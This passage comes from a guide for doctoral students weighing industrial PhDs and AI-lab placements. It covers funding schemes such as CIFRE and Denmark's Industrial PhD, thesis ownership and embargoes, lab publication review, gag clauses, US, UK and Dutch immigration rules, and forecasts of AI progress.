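The doctoral posts seem to have survived both. A recruitment site still carried Meta's advert for them on 9 September 2026, although such sites can leave old adverts up. Meta's *Research Program Manager, Academic Relations* (2026) is better evidence. It is an advert from late June for someone to run FAIR's doctoral programme across several countries and negotiate agreements with universities, and Meta would be unlikely to hire a manager for a programme it was closing. Applicants would still need to ask whether the Paris team has places for the coming year.

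The programme is small. *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025), by the French economics consultancy Asterès, counts 64 doctoral students at FAIR Paris since 2015, or about six a year, and confirms that they have CIFRE contracts. By the end of 2024, 42 had finished their thesis and 22 were still working on it.

That leaves no dropouts in ten years, which is remarkable if true. But Asterès took the career histories from LinkedIn and asked current FAIR staff to check the list, so it could easily have missed someone who quit after a year and never mentioned the doctorate online.

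Of the 42 who finished, 16 still worked for Meta and 26 had left. Asterès tracked 32 former FAIR Paris members, including both doctoral students and staff. Nine were at the French AI company Mistral, six at Google DeepMind in Paris, and only three in French public research. Two of Mistral's three founders had been doctoral students at FAIR.

A FAIR doctorate can lead to a job at another leading lab, but it's unclear how much the doctorate itself helps. Meta paid for the study, and Asterès didn't compare FAIR's students with similar people who did ordinary PhDs. Someone good enough to get one of six places a year probably had other ways to get into Google DeepMind.

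### Denmark's Industrial PhD

Denmark has a similar public scheme with stricter rules about the student's contract. According to Innovation Fund Denmark's *Industrial PhD*, a project takes three years. The fund gives the company 17,000 kroner a month towards the salary, or 612,000 in total, and up to 100,000 for travel and courses. The university gets 360,000. Candidates need a master's degree with high grades.

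The company must pay at least as much as a Danish university pays its own doctoral students. It can assign the student only the project and the training that goes with it. The contract can't stop the student from taking a job elsewhere or make them repay the cost of their training if they leave. The ban on repayment matters because a company that has paid for three years of research has reason to want its money back if the student joins a competitor.

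The company's supervisor submits the application, and Innovation Fund Denmark tries to decide within three months. In *Industrial Researcher*, the fund announced a new round of the scheme for August 2026.

### Finding a place to work on safety

None of these programmes reserves places for safety research. FAIR's list of subjects for doctoral students includes language models, reinforcement learning and computer vision, but not safety. Meta describes responsible development as part of FAIR's work, though, so a student might find a mentor there who wants to study, say, why language models mislead their users. The student would need to settle the topic before signing, since the programme manager's job includes working with FAIR's researchers to define the scope of projects.

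A CIFRE thesis can be in any field, but the topic has to fit what the employer already does, so a safety thesis needs an employer that does safety work or is about to start. Any company established in France can apply, and Google DeepMind has staff in Paris. An applicant would have to ask whether one of DeepMind's safety researchers would want a doctoral student for three years.

Non-profit associations can apply too. One that works on AI safety would have to convince ANRT that it could supervise the research, and many non-profits wouldn't qualify for the tax credit. Even without the credit, a student on the minimum salary would cost about €25,000 a year after the subsidy, if social charges are the same as in the Grenoble example. That is cheap for a full-time researcher who also works with a university laboratory. A student who already knows people at such an organisation could suggest it,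 because a small non-profit may never have heard of the scheme.

French government bodies have their own version, called COFRA, which became permanent in 2025 after a trial. A ministry or an independent public authority can host a doctoral student on the same minimum pay, but it gets no subsidy. Universities and public research organisations can't be hosts. COFRA could suit someone who wants to work on testing or regulating AI systems from inside government.

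In Denmark, applicants to the fund must explain why the project matters to the company's business, and the fund lists a weak explanation as a common fault. This is easy to explain for research on making the company's AI product resist attacks or follow instructions reliably. It is much harder for research on whether future models might deceive their developers, because most of the benefit would go to people who never buy anything from the company. A student with that sort of topic will probably do better with a fellowship or ordinary university funding.

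### Completion, papers and pay

The best evidence on outcomes comes from CIFRE, because Guillouzouic and Malgouyres compared its students with other French doctoral students. In their data, about 77 per cent of CIFRE students had defended their thesis within five years, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Most of this gap comes from where and what people study, since it shrank to 1.8 percentage points among students in the same field at the same university.

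Any advantage CIFRE students have in finishing their doctorates may have little to do with working for a company. Every CIFRE student has a salary, while only about 72 per cent of French doctoral students have funding, and the data didn't show which students in the comparison group had it. A student choosing between CIFRE and a funded university place therefore has no clear reason to expect CIFRE to make them more likely to finish.

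Completion was around 98 per cent in ANRT's own survey. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres think their lower figures partly reflect delays in updating the national thesis database. They assume the delays affect both groups equally, in which case the comparison is still valid.

CIFRE students also finished about three months sooner than others in the same field and university, among the roughly 8,000 theses with usable dates. They still took about 3.6 years on average, while the subsidy lasts three years, as a fixed-term contract normally does. Many students must therefore write their last chapters after the salary stops or while starting another job. Applicants may want to ask the company at the outset whether it has extended contracts for earlier students.

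The researchers compared the papers and jobs of 157 CIFRE graduates with those of 542 people who had done other doctorates, using a national survey of people three years after they left education. Everyone in both groups also had an engineering degree, which makes a big difference to job prospects in France.

| | CIFRE | Other doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal before finishing | 66% | 80% |
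| Wanted a public research job on finishing | 17% | 40% |
| Qualified to apply for university lectureships | 11% | 34% |
| Permanent job three years later | 55% | 41% |
| Monthly salary three years later | €2,647 | €2,454 |

The lectureship figures for CIFRE graduates are low largely because few of them applied for the qualification. Only 15 per cent did, compared with 37 per cent of the others, and most applicants in both groups got it.

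The gap in publications is harder to dismiss because CIFRE students' lower interest in academic careers doesn't fully explain it. Among people who all wanted private-sector jobs, CIFRE graduates were still about 19 percentage points less likely to have published, after adjusting for background and field. This is the study's most worrying result for someone who hopes to be hired on the strength of their papers, as Nanda advises.

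It may not apply to AI. The survey covered journals, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. It also included companies of every kind, many of which had no particular reason to want their students to publish, whereas Meta says it expects FAIR's students to do so. An applicant can check this in an afternoon by looking up what the company's previous doctoral students published and when.

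CIFRE graduates have better job outcomes, and their advantage in permanent jobs grows to 18 percentage points after adjusting for background, field and career plans. Part of this advantage arises because graduates often stay with the company that hosted them, and French law then more or less obliges the company to offer a permanent contract. People who want to be academics also tend to spend years in temporary posts, but the advantage was just as large among those who wanted to work in the private sector.

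Higher pay is less certain, with an adjusted difference of about 6 per cent. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres then tested how the results would change if CIFRE students also differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as ambition. The difference in pay fell below 2 per cent under fairly ordinary assumptions and turned negative under the harshest. The effect on permanent jobs stayed above 15 percentage points under all of them.

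Danish results are similar. Innovation Fund Denmark's *Analysis of Danish innovation policy* (2018) reports that industrial PhDs earn about 7 to 10 per cent more than both ordinary PhDs and comparable graduates without a doctorate. The Danish Agency of Science Technology and Innovation's *The Effect of the Industrial PhD Programme on Employment and Income* (2013) reports high employment among both industrial and ordinary PhDs.

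A permanent contract three years after the PhD matters less to someone choosing between AI labs than to a French engineer. The French survey also covers people who left education in 2010 or 2013, when the market for AI researchers was tiny. No figure in these studies shows how many graduates went on to lead research, which a student who follows Gleave's argument would most want to know.

### Who steers the thesis?

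An obvious objection to an industrial doctorate is that the company decides what the student works on. In France, the company and the laboratory have to agree on a research programme before they apply. The largest decision in the PhD, what to research, is therefore made first, when the student knows least, and a student who joins after the agreement has no part in it. Gleave's schedule leaves the choice of research until later.

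But an ordinary student hired for a professor's grant-funded project is no freer to choose a topic than an industrial student. The industrial student also gets two supervisors. If both regularly hear and criticise the student's ideas, that could provide more of the practice Gleave cares about than a free choice of topic with an absent adviser. The student can still choose experiments and directions within the project, and three years is long enough to learn from several choices that turn out badly.

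Unlike a funding council, a company that sells a model has a product to protect, which matters for safety research. The company may be glad to learn about a flaw it can fix quietly, but much less willing to pay for a thesis that explains why the whole approach is unsafe. The academic supervisor can push back, and should be someone whose own funding doesn't come from the same company.

### If the company changes its plans

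An AI company's priorities can also change during a three-year doctorate. Meta's chief executive presented virtual reality as the company's future in 2021, but NPR notes that by 2026 Meta was retreating from that plan. FAIR may be shifting too. Meta's *Research Scientist, FAIR SGT* (2026), an August advert for a post in Paris, describes work that covers research, engineering and deployment for both products and frontier models. A student who came for fundamental research could find in the second year that their supervisor has to meet a product deadline.

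The type of contract affects the student's job security. French employment law generally doesn't let a company end a fixed-term contract early just to save money, but it does let the company make permanent staff redundant. The 36-month contract may therefore be safer during the thesis. The permanent contract is better afterwards, since the job doesn't end with the funding.

CIFRE gives the company another reason to keep the project going. The company must send ANRT a report every year, and ANRT can suspend the subsidy if the research no longer matches the programme it approved. The risk of losing €14,000 might restrain a start-up with ten employees, but it would matter little to Meta.

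The Danish fund requires applicants to attach an exit strategy explaining how the student would continue if the company could no longer support the project. The fund doesn't usually accept an assurance that the company is financially sound. It asks for a concrete agreement, such as a signed expression of interest from another company. If the company can no longer support the project, the fund pauses it and gives the student six months to find a new host. Approving the move can then take several more months, because the fund has to recover the unspent money from the first company.

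A student elsewhere could arrange the same thing informally before signing, by asking a second company whether it would take over the project or asking the university whether it could pay for the final year.

A contract can't guarantee that the company supervisor will stay interested, though. If that supervisor resigns in the second year, the student may still be paid but have no mentor at the company, and perhaps also lose the computing power the supervisor had secured for the project. A thesis that depends on one company's unreleased model is especially vulnerable, because nobody else can provide the model. If the thesis can be finished on open models, the student could complete it without the company, provided that the academic supervisor knows the subject well enough to supervise it alone. The Danish fund won't let a student change company and university at the same time, so a student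 who moves to another company must stay at the same university. A student in any country would be wise to choose the academic supervisor at least as carefully as the company.

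## Can work done at a company go into the thesis?

A placement delays the degree much less if the results can go into the thesis. Doctoral theses in computing often consist of about three papers with an introduction and a conclusion, so a student who can't include one paper may lose a third of the research.

In an industrial doctorate, the company and the university usually negotiate whether company work can go into the thesis before the student starts. On an ordinary placement, the question may not come up until the student is writing up, when the company already has the data and the student has little bargaining power.

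### Who owns the code and the results?

Interns and student researchers are employees, and employment contracts normally give the employer the code, data and results that staff produce on the job. The University of Oregon (2020) warns that a company may also treat an intern's work as confidential. It recommends defining the company work in advance so that it doesn't overlap with the thesis. A student who wants to use the company work in the thesis needs the right to publish the relevant parts and suitable access to the data.

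Students can easily forget that they may lose access to their data when they leave the company. A student may have permission to include a graph in the thesis but be unable to tell an examiner how many runs failed, because the logs are on the company's servers and the company closed the student's account on their last day.

The university may have a claim too. According to MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication*, thesis research that uses MIT's money or facilities belongs to MIT by default. A student who finishes a company project on the university's computers could therefore have to satisfy both the company and the university. Fellows who aren't employees are bound by their fellowship agreement rather than an employment contract, and those who work mainly with open models have less to keep secret.

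Labs seldom publish the contracts their interns sign, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes some of the terms they set for outside firms that test their models. Reuters saw a contract that can bar such a firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve the full text, though it does redact confidential information. Interns can probably expect terms at least as strict, since labs set these terms even for firms they bring in for independent reviews.

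An intern probably can't change a standard contract, but their manager may be able to get written confirmation of which parts of the project can go in the thesis, who approves the paper and how long that person has to reply. Without a deadline, a company can keep a chapter out of the thesis by not answering.

### What will the university accept?

Research done for company pay or with co-authors can still go into a thesis. MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* lets students include articles with several authors, as long as they make their own role clear. A student who ran one of six experiments for a paper with 15 authors would have little material for a chapter, so leading a small project is better than helping with a large one.

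Some departments also regulate the job itself. MIT EECS's *Outside Work for EECS Graduate Students* (2025) requires consulting and similar work to be separate from the student's research. If the thesis needs something available only outside MIT, the supervisor must explain in a letter what it is and how much time the student will spend on it, and must attest that the student can't complete the thesis without it.

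Those rules are awkward for safety research, because access to an unreleased model would improve many theses, but few supervisors could honestly say that a thesis was impossible without it. The department separately handles internships that count towards its professional experience requirement, so a student in this position might do better with a summer internship.

The thesis must also be public. MIT Libraries tells students to include only findings that they may share publicly, and to leave time for any outside sponsor to review the text. If a government funder wants a security review, MIT tells students not to start the thesis until the funder has agreed to let them publish it. That would be a good rule for students at AI labs too.

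Universities allow embargoes, which keep a finished thesis from public view for a fixed period. At MIT, most last up to 90 days. The accepted grounds include a student's patent application, a government security review and a journal's refusal to publish work that has already appeared elsewhere, but not a company's wish to keep a result from its competitors. MIT's Vice President for Research can approve a longer embargo if the student gives good reasons and has a letter of support from the adviser or department head.

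UC Berkeley is more generous with embargoes: the default is two years, and students can request longer ones, according to the University of California's *Specific Campus Policies and Practices Related to Open Access for Theses* (2018). The University of California's *Policy on Open Access for Theses and Dissertations* still requires students to submit the final thesis before they get the degree.

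An embargo helps only if the material will stop being confidential by the time the embargo ends. UC Santa Cruz notes that concerns about sensitive material usually remain after that, and advises students to deal with them another way. An embargo also doesn't help if the lab won't let the committee see a chapter, because the committee has to read the thesis before passing it.

### How openly do the labs publish?

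In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former staff said the company was reluctant to release anything that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than their models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid looking hostile.

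DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers. According to ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, it said its policy is to give companies affected by a security flaw a chance to act before the paper comes out, and that it had published some security papers this way. A student who found such a flaw might therefore face a delay rather than a refusal.

A month before the Financial Times report, Carlini said that a main reason he left DeepMind was the difficulty of getting papers approved. He said he had published only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules, which an intern with five months and no reputation can't do. He expected Anthropic to publish its safety research because the company didn't think safety should be a competitive advantage, but he acknowledged that he had received assurances others might not get.

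Other staff accounts also suggest that Anthropic is more open about safety than OpenAI. They come from *on closed door safety research*, a 2025 post by a MATS participant. Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, both said that staff could usually publish safety work but that not all of it was published. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get there, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, had mostly been free to publish.

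The post's author is confident that the labs keep some safety research to themselves, but suspects that most unpublished work stays unpublished for mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write up a small result. An intern's work is at real risk of going unpublished, because the mentor may move on to another project after the internship and never finish the paper.

The commercial pressure continued in 2026. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that it prevented companies from sharing some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. He was talking about AI research in general, and DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish.

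A student will learn more about how open a lab is by asking a team's previous interns whether their papers came out, and how long approval took, than by counting the lab's papers. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, found 233 papers on DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023, and 86 posts on Anthropic's blog and 59 on OpenAI's up to 2025. These totals cover all kinds of research and leave out whatever the labs refused to release.

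### One project, three possible decisions

Suppose a fourth-year student spends February to June 2027 at a lab, measuring how often an unreleased model hides its mistakes from users. They plan to submit their thesis in May 2028, with this study as one of its three main chapters. At the end of September 2027, they send their paper on the study to the lab for approval.

If the lab approves the paper, nearly everything in it can go in the thesis. But a thesis chapter often includes failed experiments and details that the paper left out, and the approval may not cover these, so the student should ask the lab to approve the chapter as well. The lab may also insist on leaving out how it trained the model, in which case the committee will have to judge an experiment that nobody outside the lab can repeat.

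If the lab delays the paper by a year, the student can't publish until the end of September 2028, four months after the thesis is due. A 90-day hold at MIT starts 30 days after the last day of classes, so it would end around the middle of September, two weeks too soon. The lab's reasons would also have to fit one of the grounds MIT accepts. At Berkeley, a two-year embargo would cover the delay if the lab let the committee read the chapter. Otherwise the student would have to leave the chapter out or graduate later.

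If the lab refuses, the student can't use the results, the lab's code or even the fact that the model hides its mistakes. They can still use their general skills and anything already public, but they won't get a thesis chapter from the placement. They could ask again once the lab has released the model, since the lab may then have less to protect.

The student can limit the loss by running the same test on open models at the university.

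| Lab's decision | What enters the thesis without an open-model study | What enters it with one |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | The lab study | Both studies, one of which others can repeat |
| Delays by a year | Nothing, unless an embargo covers the delay or the student graduates later | The open-model study |
| Refuses | Nothing | The open-model study |

This works only if the lab doesn't also own the open-model study, as it probably would if the student did the work during the placement with the lab's code. It is safer to develop the test at the university and post it publicly before the placement starts, because the lab would then have little basis for claiming it.

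The student must also keep the lab's confidential information out of the university study. MIT EECS asks students whether they might use a company's confidential information in their thesis by accident, and this student easily could. For example, if they learned at the lab that the model hides mistakes mainly after one kind of training, they would know which open models to test. A list of planned experiments, dated before the placement, would help show that the student already had the idea.

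Suppose the second study takes an extra month, and saves four months of work if the lab delays or refuses. It saves time on average if the chance of a delay or refusal is more than one in four. No lab publishes that figure, and a student who can't risk losing the chapter might do the second study even if the chance were lower. But the open models may not hide their mistakes at all. If only the newest models do, the university version could be a much weaker chapter.

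### What if the adviser also works for the company?

Some professors work part time for AI companies or own shares in them. An adviser like this can be useful, because they may know who approves papers and how to persuade those people. But the adviser also helps decide what the student works on and when the thesis is good enough. They might steer the student towards a problem that helps the company's product, or be slow to challenge the company when it refuses to release a paper.

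This can happen without bad faith. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, worries about the growing number of academics leaving for AI companies, and compares them to regulators who take jobs in the industry they oversee. Such a move can change someone's incentives too subtly for anyone to notice.

To find these conflicts, MIT EECS has students disclose their outside work. A worksheet covers whether the supervisor is involved in the work or has a financial interest in it, whether the student will get equity in the company, and whether the work could restrict what the student publishes. If there may be a conflict, those involved must agree on a plan to manage it. An academic adviser or graduate counsellor, the graduate office and the department head all review the request, so the research supervisor can't approve it alone.

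The process has a weak point because it starts with the supervisor's endorsement. Students may not want to ask how many shares their supervisor owns when the supervisor will also write their reference. But the worksheet allows students to discuss the conflict with the department's graduate officer, and MIT has a support office for students who feel pressure to take on work they don't want. A sensible plan would add a second adviser with no ties to the company, who could judge the student's progress and read any chapter about the company's models.

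### Can a student criticise the company that pays them?

A student can be free to publish a paper and still have a contract that forbids them to criticise the company. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, drew attention to a clause in some British contracts that banned staff for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive then told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. In November Google said its terms for new hires no longer banned criticism after employment. Existing contracts didn't change, and the new terms can still restrict people while they work there.

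If the new terms also cover student posts, a student on a five-month placement could criticise the company in a thesis written afterwards. Someone on an industrial doctorate with similar terms would be an employee while writing most or all of the thesis, so they should ask the company to exempt it. Neither could reveal confidential results, because confidentiality duties normally continue after a job ends.

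British law overrides these clauses for some kinds of whistleblowing. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show something such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. Evidence that a model was dangerous might qualify, but a finding that it was less honest than a competitor's probably wouldn't. Anyone considering this should see a lawyer before putting confidential material in a thesis.

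A company can also ask for changes to a paper's tone. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in 2020 that a senior Google manager had told researchers who wrote a study on recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google later promised to change its review process and said most papers wouldn't need extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

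A student who hopes for a job offer from the company may soften a finding without being asked to. A committee member with no ties to the company can compare the conclusions with the data and question any that seem too mild.

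## What do immigration rules allow?

Immigration law can forbid a placement even when the lab, the university and the adviser all agree to it. This matters especially in the United States, where most people who earn computing doctorates hold temporary visas. By early December 2026, courts had blocked three federal attempts to tighten the rules, and a fourth was still a proposal.

### F-1 status

Most international doctoral students in the US hold F-1 status, which is for full-time study. They can stay as long as they remain enrolled and keep making progress. After they finish, they normally have 60 days to leave or change status. They need specific permission to work off campus.

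The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to replace this open-ended stay with fixed terms of up to four years. A student who took the median 5.7 years would have had to apply for an extension. According to Mondaq's *DHS Ends ‘Duration Of Status’ For International Students* (2026), the rule would also have stopped most graduate students from changing university or subject, so a student whose adviser moved to another university could rarely have followed.

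A federal judge in Boston postponed the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down on 16 November. The old system therefore remains in force, as National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* explains, though the government could still appeal.

### Internships as part of the degree

Curricular practical training, or CPT, is the usual permission for an internship during a degree. The university authorises it, for a particular employer and set dates, so the student doesn't have to wait for a federal work permit. Students normally need a full academic year of study first.

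The training must be "an integral part of an established curriculum". Since 1991, the government had accepted an optional internship if it carried academic credit. In August 2026 the Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), the DHS office that certifies universities to take foreign students, adopted a stricter reading. Its *Guidance for Designated School Officials regarding Curricular Practical Training* (2026) allowed an internship only if every student in the programme had to do one.

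Few computing doctorates require every student to do an internship, so this would have ruled out most lab placements. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department might have been an exception because it has a professional experience requirement. Columbia refused CPT to more than 120 students that autumn, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Court blocks DHS policy limiting international student training opportunities*.

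On 17 November, another Boston judge blocked the guidance while the case continues. Universities may now approve optional internships for credit again but don't have to, according to *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) by the law firm Jackson Lewis. Columbia soon resumed reviewing applications. UC Irvine had not changed its process a week later, according to New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026).

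Barnard, an undergraduate college affiliated with Columbia, resumed CPT approvals for international students on 25 November, but students must take a course linked to the work. If a court reverses the order, Barnard will honour permission it has already given but may pause pending applications (Hindustan Times, *Columbia-affiliated Barnard College resumes CPT approvals for international students*, 2026). A student with an offer for summer 2027 would therefore do well to apply early and ask how their own university would treat approved and pending applications after a reversal.

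A student who does 12 months or more of full-time CPT loses the right to optional practical training, the main form of post-study work permission, at that degree level. Less than 12 months doesn't affect that right. Full time means more than 20 hours a week, so two 24-week student researcher posts at Google would bring a student within about a month of the limit, and adding a summer internship would exceed it.

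Immigration officers may check a former student's CPT years later, when an employer sponsors them for a work visa or permanent residence. Jackson Lewis advises employers to keep the authorisation, offer letter and job description, and students should keep their own copies. Anyone whose university authorised optional CPT during the dispute should get legal advice before a later visa application.

### Working after a master's

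Optional practical training (OPT) lets F-1 students work in their field for up to 12 months at each education level. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can apply for another 24 months (Newsroom America, *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, 2026). OPT requires a federal work permit, which can take months to arrive.

A student who leaves a PhD with a master's in computer science can therefore often work at a lab for three years. The extension requires a formal training plan and an employer that uses E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work. A student who withdraws with no degree usually gets no post-study OPT, and has only 15 days to leave the country if the university approved the withdrawal. So a master's may be worth getting for the three years of work permission, even if it adds little to a good publication record.

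The university's international office needs to change the student's immigration record to the master's programme before the student drops the doctorate. The student can then apply for OPT from 90 days before the master's programme ends until 60 days after. Someone who withdraws first and arranges the master's degree later could lose permission to work.

Students who used their 12 months of Optional Practical Training (OPT) after an earlier American master's normally can't get another 12 months at the master's level. But someone who leaves with a master's, works for a few years and later finishes a PhD can qualify again at the doctoral level.

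Students can also use OPT before they graduate, though this reduces the time they have left. The 24-month extension can only follow a period of OPT after the degree. A doctoral student who uses all 12 months early therefore gives up as much as three years of work after the PhD.

This system may soon become very expensive. In *Optional Practical Training Fees* (October 2026), DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 each time after that. Universities could pass the cost on to students or employers. The public comment period closed on 9 November, and the fees were not in force in early December. El Cronista's *F-1 students could face a $70,000 fee to work in the US* (2026) reports that, if DHS adopts the rule as proposed, the fees would start 60 days after it publishes the final version and wouldn't apply to recommendations already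 submitted.

Three years of OPT after a master's would cost $100,000, because the extension counts as a second recommendation. Also using OPT for a placement during the degree would bring the total to $130,000. A lab might pay that for a permanent researcher. It is hard to see who would pay $70,000 for a 12-week Google internship that earns the student at most about $36,000, or for an Anthropic fellowship whose whole stipend is slightly less than the fee. According to Financial Express' *US proposes steep OPT fees for international students*, DHS accepts that universities might refuse to pay for weaker candidates.

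### Why leave usually ends the right to stay

F-1 status depends on full-time enrolment. When a student takes leave for a job, the university normally has to end their immigration record, which also ends their permission to stay and work. Students can sometimes keep their status while taking fewer courses for medical reasons, but that doesn't let them take a lab job.

A student who has been away for more than five months usually needs a new F-1 record to return, and perhaps a new visa. They may also have to study for another full academic year before they can do practical training. Stanford may keep a student's place for two years, but it can't guarantee that the government will let them back in.

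The student could instead work in another country where they already have permission to work, perhaps at a lab's office there. They could also get a different American status before the leave starts, such as an O-1 visa for people with extraordinary ability, though few third-year students would qualify for one.

Doctoral students who have finished their courses may not need to take leave, because they can apply to do OPT full time while they remain enrolled and write the dissertation. This could allow close to a year at a lab, but a full 12 months would use up the OPT that the student would want after graduating. The university would have to agree that the student was still making progress on the thesis while working full time. Students need individual legal advice on any of these arrangements before they sign a contract or stop enrolling.

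### Moving to an H-1B visa

A student who wants to stay at an American lab after OPT will often need an H-1B, an employer-sponsored temporary visa for skilled workers. Companies normally have to enter an annual lottery, registering in March for jobs that start in October. Many universities and research non-profits are exempt.

A student who started three years of OPT in June 2027 could enter in 2028, 2029 and 2030. If the chance of success were one in three each time, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting a place. With only 12 months of OPT, they would probably get one try.

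In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions, and a year later he extended it to 21 September 2027. Courts in Massachusetts and California have blocked the fee, and the government has appealed both decisions. Davies and Mochernak (2026) report in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* that the injunction was still in place at the end of November. Business Today reports in *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* that officials have begun approving petitions without the payment but will collect it if the court orders are lifted.

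The charge is aimed at people hired from abroad. Students who change directly to an H-1B from within the US are generally exempt, according to Foresight Law Offices' *The 100,000 Dollar H 1B Visa Fee Hurdle* (2026). A student who goes abroad during a leave of absence could therefore cost much more to hire if the government wins its appeals. Anyone planning to travel while a change of status is pending should speak to a lawyer first.

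A lab's layoffs may also affect its ability to sponsor H-1B workers. A September 2026 executive order requires agencies to consider whether a sponsoring company has recently laid off similar American staff or plans to, according to Greenberg Traurig's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* (2026). Applicants may want to ask about this at a company like Meta, which cut thousands of jobs in May.

### Four offers in the third year

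Suppose a third-year PhD student on F-1 status has finished their courses and exams and met the requirements for a master's. They have no earlier American degree and have never used practical training. Their university has resumed approving optional internships for credit. They have four offers, all in the United States.

| Offer | Is it open? | What it uses up | Where to get individual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
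| 12-week summer internship | Yes, on CPT if the university approves | About three months towards the 12-month CPT limit | International office, on credit and dates |
| Four-month fellowship with no visa sponsorship | Possibly on CPT; otherwise on OPT if the permit arrives in time | Four months towards the CPT limit, or four of the 12 months of OPT | International office and a lawyer, on whether the fellowship qualifies |
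| One year's leave for a lab job | Not on F-1 status | The student's F-1 status, and possibly eligibility for practical training until they have studied for another year | A lawyer, on another visa and the way back |
| Leaving with a master's for a permanent job | Yes, on OPT | OPT at master's level, up to three years with the extension | International office and a lawyer, on the order of the paperwork |

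The fellowship is the least certain option. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, but a lab with that policy may still accept someone who already has permission to work. CPT may not fit, however, because SEVP describes it as training with a sponsoring employer that has an agreement with the university, and Anthropic doesn't employ its fellows itself. The student would need to ask whether the university would authorise CPT and who would sign the forms as the employer. Ordinary OPT is more flexible about the type of work, but the proposed fee could make it unaffordable.

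If the university authorised both the internship and the fellowship as CPT, the student would have used about seven months of it and could still get three years of work permission after the PhD. Leaving with a master's would start those three years earlier. On immigration grounds alone, the student has little reason to leave early unless they expect post-study permission to become harder to get before they graduate. The proposed fee makes that a reasonable worry, though November's court decisions show that the rules can change back quickly.

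### The United Kingdom

International students on degree courses in Britain can usually work up to 20 hours a week during term and full time during vacations. Doctoral students often misread this rule. Their studies continue through the summer, so a full-time summer internship at Google DeepMind in London would break the limit unless the university counts those weeks as vacation.

A placement can exceed 20 hours if it is an assessed and integral part of the course. Some doctoral training centres build placements into the degree, but an internship that a student finds alone may not qualify. The university's visa office should confirm in writing that the placement qualifies before the student starts.

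Suspending a doctorate in Britain causes much the same problem as in America. If the break lasts more than 60 days, the university normally has to stop sponsoring the student, and the Home Office can then cancel their permission to stay. Even if Oxford approves a suspension for a relevant job, the student may have no right to do that job on a student visa.

In Britain, doctoral students can also switch to a Skilled Worker visa after 24 months of study, without finishing the degree, if a licensed employer sponsors them and the job meets the salary and skill rules. Most other students have to finish their course first. A third-year student with an offer from a London lab could therefore start work without leaving the country, then apply for student permission again if they returned to the PhD. They should get legal advice on both moves before suspending their studies.

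Students who finish a doctorate can apply for a Graduate visa, which lets them work for three years without a sponsor. The visa lasts two years for people with other degrees, or 18 months if they apply on or after 1 January 2027. Someone who leaves with an MPhil may qualify for the shorter visa, but should check that changing course hasn't affected their eligibility. They would get less time to work than if they had finished the PhD, unlike a student in the US who leaves with a master's.

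### Doctoral employees in the Netherlands

A PhD candidate from outside the EU who works for a Dutch university usually has a residence permit as a researcher or highly skilled migrant. The limits on students' working hours don't apply, because the doctorate is a job. But the permit is tied to that job, and a candidate who resigns or takes unpaid leave to join a company may no longer qualify for it.

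The company would normally need to be a recognised sponsor and support a new permit. For a short placement, the university may be able to remain the employer while the candidate works at the company. Both should check with the immigration service whether the permit covers that work.

PhD graduates can apply for an "orientation year", which lets them take almost any job for 12 months while they look for a longer-term post. They can apply up to three years after finishing, so someone who first spends a year at a lab abroad could still use it to return.

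## How should expected AI progress change the choice?

A student who stays in a PhD gives up useful work now to do better work later. That is worthwhile only if people's research still matters once the student finishes. Forecasts published in 2026 imply that it might matter for about another year, or for decades.

### The forecasts

The prominent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

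The group's forecasts have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, as of April, for the easier milestone of automated coding. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

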